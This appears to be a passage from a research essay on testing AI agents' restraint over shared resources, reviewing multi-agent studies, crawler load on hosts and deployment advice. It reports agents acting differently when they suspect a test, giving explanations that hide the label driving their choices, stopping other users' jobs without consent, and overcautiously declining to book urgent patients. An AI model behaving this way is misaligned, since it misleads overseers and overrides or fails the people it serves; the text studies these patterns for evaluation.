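A test with no later users must also have no observers, because an agent may hold back to impress whoever is watching. A language model might also spare fish because they are animals, so a researcher should repeat the test with an energy reserve. Networks that don't process language can't read an offer, but in an orchard the colour of an apple could signal its value, provided that the agents met the full range of colours in training.

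### Raising the cost of helping

Nobody appears to have published this measurement for a renewable commons, but a November 2026 paper used the central step. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo) studied whether language models act as though other models can be benefited or harmed. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 monitored conversations in which one AI agent insulted another that was helping it. Claude could let the conversation continue without penalty, or intervene and leave other conversations unreviewed. The instructions stated how many would go unreviewed, and the researchers varied that number.

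| Other conversations left unreviewed | 0 or 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of intervening | 100% | 92% | 68% | 48% | 35% | 28% | 18% |

The switching point is a penalty of a little under 30 conversations. Each rate is based on 60 decisions, except the rate at a penalty of 30, which is based on 120. Cassel and colleagues also checked that the model had noticed the penalty. When there was no penalty for intervening, the model never gave the queue as a reason for its choice. In one batch of runs with penalties of 30 and above, they asked it afterwards what had limited its choices, and it named the penalty all 480 times. A commons study should include the same check, because an agent that doesn't notice an offer will look as though it has turned it down.

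However, the curve covers only three of the six conversations the researchers tried. In the other three, Claude intervened 80 to 100 per cent of the time at every price, so they excluded those as unresponsive. With all six included, the rate at a price of 200 would be between 49 and 59 per cent instead of 18, and the switching point might lie above the highest price tested. The selection makes sense for its purpose, which was to choose a price for later experiments, but it would badly distort an estimate of how much the model cares.

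The sacrifice also hurt other conversations in Claude's care, so the experiment measured how Claude balanced two duties. The lake test measures what an agent will give up of its own, and the two results could differ. Cassel and colleagues call what they measured "apparent" welfare regard, because the same conduct could come from a general aversion to anything that looks like harm. The drained lake is meant to detect this kind of alternative explanation, and their experiment had no equivalent.

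### The same payoffs in a different story

In early tests of language models, it was hard to write scenarios that posed the intended problem. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, had people and a GPT-3 model write everyday scenarios with the structure of a known game, and released 786 of them. Prisoner's Dilemmas were the hardest to write. When the researchers rechecked a sample of 20, they disagreed with the paid reviewers' judgments in 85 per cent of cases. Many of the human-written attempts were actually different games. A scenario about a shared resource can fail in the same way, for instance if the story implies that the stock will recover whatever anyone does.

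The larger instruction-trained GPT-3 models tended to choose fair or cooperative actions, with no significant difference between scenarios that described a single meeting and those that described endlessly repeated meetings. Self-interest doesn't explain this well, because an agent protecting its own future should have cooperated less in a single meeting. But Chan and colleagues suggest that the models may have been repeating examples of fair dealing from their training text, which wouldn't be evidence of concern for others. Telling the largest model to act as a game theorist made it much less cooperative. The later models in CoopEval defect in single meetings, so findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next.

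*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) varies the story around a game while keeping the game the same. The simulation, MoralSim, uses a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. Each has a neutral version and three moral versions, which are about honest reporting to a business partner, protecting users' privacy and avoiding pollution. The opponent either always cooperates or always defects, and in half of the set-ups a low payoff ends the run early. The researchers ran each of the 32 set-ups five times for each of nine models and did not give the agents a goal.

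| Model | Cooperation, neutral story | Cooperation, moral stories | Match with opponent's last move, moral stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 76% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% | 61% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 8% | 56% |

All nine models cooperated more in the moral stories and earned less as a result. In rounds where a low payoff could end the run, GPT-4o stayed above the survival threshold every time in the neutral story but only 54 per cent of the time in the moral ones. Its cooperation in the moral stories clearly wasn't just a way to earn more, but it could still have been responding to the moral language as a hint about what the researchers wanted.

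The last column of the table indicates how much each agent copied its opponent. An agent that ignores its opponent scores 50 per cent, because half the opponents always cooperate and half always defect. Qwen scored exactly 50 in the neutral story, where it never cooperated. Claude's 76 per cent suggests that much of its behaviour depended on its opponent's, so its cooperation rate alone would be a poor guide to how it would treat a lake it shared with over-harvesters.

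MoralSim has no renewable stock and doesn't gradually increase the payoff an agent gives up by making the moral choice. Combining the two methods could show how much an agent's restraint depends on the way the resource is described. For example, most of the restraint depends on the description if the agent's switching point is 200 tonnes for "a lake that a village depends on" but 20 for "pool B", with the same regrowth and the same later users.

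### Wording, memory and suspicion of a test

Small changes in labels can affect the results more than the property the test is meant to measure. In another experiment by Cassel and colleagues, Claude gave resources to a GPT-5.5 agent labelled with Claude's own model name 51 per cent of the time, but to a real copy of itself labelled GPT-5.5 only 15 per cent of the time. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) found that models' stated preferences generally correlated with their behaviour, but that their responses weren't consistent when the researchers altered the set-up. A study that repeats one wording many times should therefore count the results as one observation. Ten independently written versions that vary the names, the order of the options and the type of resource would be a reasonable minimum.

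A model may also remember the right answer to a well-known problem. GovSim has been public since 2024, and a model could have learned from accounts of it that five fishers should take 10 tonnes each. Changing the regrowth rule tests for this. If the remaining fish grow by half each month instead of doubling, the largest sustainable catch from a full lake is about 33 tonnes, or 6.7 per fisher. An agent that still takes 10 is probably following a remembered figure or can't do the calculation. Asking it to calculate the sustainable catch in a separate task, where it gains nothing by taking more, would show which explanation is right.

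Models may behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In the welfare-regard study, models mention this suspicion in fewer than 1 per cent of transcripts, but Cassel and colleagues still expect it to affect their behaviour, since a model needn't write down everything that affects its choice. One control is to make the harvesting decision a small part of a long, ordinary task. Another is to tell a random half of the agents that they are in a simulation. If the switching point is higher in that half, suspicion is probably raising it in the other half too.

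An agent's explanation of why it acted is weak evidence of its motive. In the same resource-sharing experiment, Claude usually cited efficiency when it gave resources to agents labelled Claude. When it kept resources from agents with other labels, it usually cited the need to focus on its own task. The situations were otherwise identical, so the label made the difference, but neither explanation mentioned it. Researchers should measure what agents take in one session and ask about their values in another, because an agent that has just said it cares about the resource may act accordingly.

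Small samples can produce a convincing preference by chance. The conversation monitor intervened in 85 per cent of 60 episodes when the insulted agent had Claude's name, and in 63 per cent when it had another. In 120 new episodes per name, the gap shrank from nearly 22 points to 2.7 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Results from identical set-ups differed by up to 35 points between runs.

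A study needs about 100 decisions in each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 40 and 60 per cent, and about 400 for a difference between 45 and 55 per cent. With ten wordings and ten runs of each, the lake test would take 100 decisions at each of six prices in four versions, or 2,400 in all. That is twice as many as in the welfare-regard price experiment, but each is a single choice and takes little compute. The researcher should fit a separate switching point for each wording, report the spread, and repeat the test on another day. For trained networks, ten separately trained groups per method would be a sensible start.

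The test also needs checking on agents whose motives are known. A researcher can train one network on its own catch alone, another on its own catch plus 0.4 of everyone else's, and a third with a penalty for a low stock. The second network must still be rewarded for the others' catches after it leaves, or it will learn to ignore them. If the test doesn't recover a weight close to 0.4 for that network, its results for a language model can't be trusted.

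## Applying the methods to shared systems in use

AI agents already share websites, computing budgets, rate-limited services and codebases. None of these closely matches the 100-tonne lake, because what the agents use up doesn't grow back from what they leave. Some of it returns as soon as the agents stop, and some returns only if somebody pays for it.

We can tell congestion from depletion by imagining that every agent stops for a day. If everything then works normally, the problem was congestion. If something is still missing, such as money or a maintainer who has quit, the agents have depleted it.

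| System | What agents use up | Does it recover? | Who bears the cost | Who can set limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website open to crawlers | Server capacity, bandwidth and staff time | Capacity at once; money and time do not | The host and its other visitors | The host, if it can recognise crawlers |
| Computing budget | Money or tokens, the units of text a model processes | Only when the owner adds more | Users whose jobs don't run | The owner |
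| Rate-limited service | Requests allowed per hour | Fully, at the start of the next hour | Others under the same limit | The provider |
| Codebase | Time on test machines, and reviewers' attention | Machine time at once; attention slowly | Maintainers and waiting contributors | Maintainers and the hosting site |

Suppose a service accepts 600 requests an hour from a company's agents. If they use all 600 in ten minutes, they wait 50 minutes and then have 600 again. As in Mori and Johnson's fixed-capacity system, these agents only need to spread their requests out. The people who maintain a free service are probably the closest parallel to a fish stock, because each one who gives up leaves more work for the rest.

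### Crawlers and the people who pay for them

Crawlers are programs that fetch web pages automatically, and many now collect training data for language models. Reading a page doesn't use it up, but serving it takes up some of the host's server capacity. In March 2025 the small code-hosting site SourceHut (2025) reported that aggressive crawlers were disrupting its service. It blocked several cloud providers, including Google and Microsoft, so their customers with a legitimate reason to connect had to email for an exception. A week later it began making the browsers of logged-out visitors solve a small computing puzzle.

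In *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, SourceHut's founder, DeVault (2025), wrote that dealing with the crawlers had taken between 20 and 100 per cent of his working time each week for months. The site had dozens of brief outages a week, and important projects were delayed by weeks or months. The crawlers ignored robots.txt, the file in which a site states what they may fetch. They used tens of thousands of addresses, each making no more than one request in any period he measured, so a limit per address would have stopped none of them. This is an angry personal account, but Ryabitsev-Prime, who helps run the servers behind the Linux kernel, confirmed that the problem was real and said it took up much of his own time.

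*How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that bandwidth for images and video at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, largely because of automated programs. Bots accounted for about 35 per cent of page views but at least 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic, so a bot's page view causes roughly 3.4 times as much expensive traffic as a person's. People tend to read the same popular pages, which Wikimedia keeps in data centres near them, while crawlers also fetch obscure pages that have to come from a central data centre.

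The extra load also uses up spare capacity. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a long debate video on his Wikipedia page, and some of Wikimedia's connections filled up for about an hour. Mueller and colleagues say the site should have handled such a surge easily. HaeB, a wiki editor, objected in a comment under the republished article that Wikimedia had offered no bulk download of its media files for over a decade, so crawlers had no considerate way to collect them. Mueller replied that bots also scrape material that is available in bulk. Both points can be true, and a bulk download is still worth offering because it makes restraint easier for any operator willing to use it.

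Most of this is congestion, but repeated congestion can cause a loss that remains after the traffic stops. In *Thank you, AI* (2026), a developer describes giving up a self-hosted site for browsing code and pointing its links to large commercial hosts instead. Crawlers kept requesting the missing pages, and logs of millions of failed requests filled the server's disk and caused another outage.

A crawler's operator has the same incentive as Hardin's herdsman, because it keeps everything it collects while the host pays for most of the serving. *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (Willison, 2024) quotes Read the Docs, a host for software documentation, on a single crawler that downloaded 73 terabytes in a month and ran up $5,000 in bandwidth charges. These cases are evidence of that incentive, but they do not show whether any training method works. The affected hosts did not build the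 crawlers and cannot retrain them.

The hosts can change access to their systems. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026) records that Wikimedia announced rate limits across all its programming interfaces in March 2026. Crossref's *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability* (2026) sets limits by type of request, aimed at a small number of users who send many complex queries from several addresses. Basing limits on the resources a request uses is sensible, since this varies so much across Wikimedia's traffic.

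Such limits need upkeep. In June 2026, SourceHut (2026) disabled many of its web pages to stay online after crawlers got past its usual defences, which made the site worse for ordinary users. In August, SourceHut (2026) banned new projects written with generative AI. It said that such projects tend to waste time on its test machines and can cause outages, but that its reasons were mainly political and ethical, so the ban is only partly an example of a host protecting its capacity.

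### When each user has a separate agent

Language-model agents can manage a shared resource badly even when nobody intends to take too much. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, compared one agent serving every user with teams that gave each user a separate agent. The study tested up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, in 77 scenarios across four simulated environments.

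The table gives results for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, in that order, when team members could message one another. In the first two environments, the score is the value of the finished work as a share of the highest possible value. In the clinic, it is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing one for good.

| Environment | Shared resource | One agent for all | One agent per user | What helped |
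|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | A token budget for one night | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% | A team lead told to put valuable jobs first |
| Merge queue | One or two test machines before a release deadline | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% | A stated order of priority, with the last change dropped |
| Clinic | A full appointment calendar | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% | Firm booking instructions |
| Personal assistant | A group order or booking | About twice the team's success rate | – | No checkout until the agent has read its messages |

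Greed explains little of this. In the API-key environment, many agents in large teams did nothing at all. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Larger teams also scored lower because they used tokens on jobs that never finished. GPT and Qwen agents interfered more, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without agreement about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so total output alone would have made the interference look like good management.

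In the clinic, fitting in an urgent patient meant moving a routine appointment, and the agents were often too reluctant to do it. Opus 5 agents tended to offer a later day, and Sonnet 5 agents suggested a waiting list, self-care or the emergency department. Success rose to 95 per cent for Opus 5 and 92 per cent for Sonnet 5, in each case higher than with a single agent, after instructions were added to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call. Training these agents to hold back more would probably have made them less successful.

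The personal assistants often placed orders before seeing relevant messages. One user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and that request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order. But the agent had the message in view when it ordered in only 47 to 67 per cent of runs. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. For Opus 5, 73 per cent of these cases then succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when they were rerun without changes. Letting only a lead agent place the order had worked best for the token budget, but here 47 per cent succeeded, almost the same as with unchanged reruns.

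A message channel didn't reliably help either. Teams collapsed without one in the API-key and personal-assistant environments, but in the clinic most models did as well or better without it, since the agents could already read shared patient notes. Another drawback of a lead is that somebody needs the authority to appoint one, which is easy inside a company but hard among strangers' agents on a public site.

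These environments test coordination over fixed amounts of resources that do not regrow. The researchers changed the agents' instructions and permissions without retraining them. Paliskara and colleagues are releasing three of the four environments, all except the merge queue, as a benchmark called MAMUBench, with 74 scenarios. A developer could use it to check whether a trained agent has become more considerate or merely less active. Running each scenario once with an Opus 5 team takes about 3.4 billion tokens, so few groups will be able to repeat it often.

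### Many similar agents at once

Copies of one model tend to make the same choice at the same moment, which can turn a mild shortage into a severe one. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs. This was purely congestion, since the system would have recovered as soon as the programs stopped.

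Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a game in a shared codebase. The share of proposed changes that reached the main version fell as groups grew, steeply for the older models. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 proposals but completed few of them. Groups of Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview agents avoided most conflicts by rarely editing one another's files, so a high acceptance rate doesn't show that agents have learned to share. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted.

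Giving every agent the same information can make crowding worse. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave agents a shared forecast in a game with two roads. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes if it alone had switched roads. When 15 agents played with 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44, a difference that the group's average would not show.

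In Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026), 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents had three hours to build a thriving civilisation in Minecraft, where forests can regrow. Within 90 seconds they had cut down almost all the trees within reach of their starting point. The agent that became their leader then wrote a plan telling the others to protect and replant saplings, look for wood further away and leave unripe wheat alone. The agents shared one goal, so duplicated effort is a likelier cause than selfishness. This was a single run, but it does show how little time a group this size has to work out rules once harvesting begins.

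### A working order for a deployment

The operator should first measure the stock directly rather than rely on the agents' reports. It should record what is left after each period and count each request according to the resources needed to serve it. Use should count against the person or company behind an agent, because counting by address or by agent is easy to evade. Even careful measurement can miss disguised traffic. heise online's *Wikipedia: Bot traffic increasingly disguises itself as human* reports that in May and June 2025, large numbers of bots visited Wikipedia while designed to look like human readers.

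The operator should next set a safe limit and enforce it outside the agents, so that it holds whatever they decide. If the resource renews, the limit should be based on the latest measurement of the stock, and the individual quotas must not add up to more than the group can safely take. For server capacity, a limit on speed is enough. In its policy for bots, for instance, Wikimedia asks them to download media at no more than 25 megabits a second, or about 270 gigabytes a day. At that rate, the crawler that took 73 terabytes from Read the Docs in a month would have needed nine months.

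A budget that doesn't renew needs a rule about which jobs may start. Suppose agents want to run 12 jobs of 24 million tokens each on a budget of 100 million. If all 12 start together and use tokens at the same rate, each gets about a third of what it needs and none finishes. If the operator starts a job only when the remaining budget can cover the whole job, four finish and 4 million tokens are left. Users still have to decide which four to run, so the rule needs a stated order of priority.

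The operator should then test the group under scarcity, with the limit on, in a copy of the system where failure does no harm. The test should include every agent, because a test with four Sonnet 5 agents would have missed most of the inactivity that appeared with sixteen. Demand should range from below supply to well above it, with a sudden cut in supply in some runs and at least one agent that takes all it can. Repeating some runs with one agent serving everyone shows how much the separate agents lose by failing to coordinate.

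If the group fails, the easiest remedies to try first are naming a lead, writing down priorities, and checking that agents have read their messages. *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) supports naming somebody responsible, though its evidence comes from software and consulting tasks that don't involve a shared resource. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to look for safety failures in the system as a whole, and more likely to deflect responsibility for those they found. Either a designated safety lead or a written safety specification brought teams back to the standard of a single agent, but group chat and mutual criticism did not do so reliably.

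Training comes after that and applies only to agents the operator controls. The reward should count other users' finished work as well as the agent's own. The operator should leave some of the measures below out of the reward, because an agent can learn to improve a measure without improving its conduct. The trained group then has to repeat the scarcity test with unfamiliar partners, and the external limit stays in place even if the group passes.

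Once the system is running, these are the signs to watch for:

| Warning sign | What to compare | Where it has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Falling reserve | The stock left after each period, or the reserve gap where a reference level exists | The energy-reserve experiment |
| Retry storm | Requests sent and jobs accepted | Anthropic's job queue |
| Abandoned work | Budget spent on finished and unfinished jobs | Large teams in Paliskara and colleagues' API-key environment |
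| Idle members | The share of agents that act, as the group grows | The same teams |
| Overrides | Jobs that agents stop with and without their owners' consent | GPT and Qwen teams in that environment |
| Scattered identities | Requests per address and total requests | DeVault's crawlers |
| Uneven burden | Results for each kind of user, besides the average | The two roads of Ezaki and colleagues |

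Unused capacity is a warning sign too. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes agents that fail to use more of a resource when more becomes available. An operator who sees work waiting while the stock is ample should raise the limit or restate the priorities. If the reserve is falling or there is a retry storm, the operator should tighten the limit before looking for the cause because, unlike retraining, a new limit takes effect immediately.
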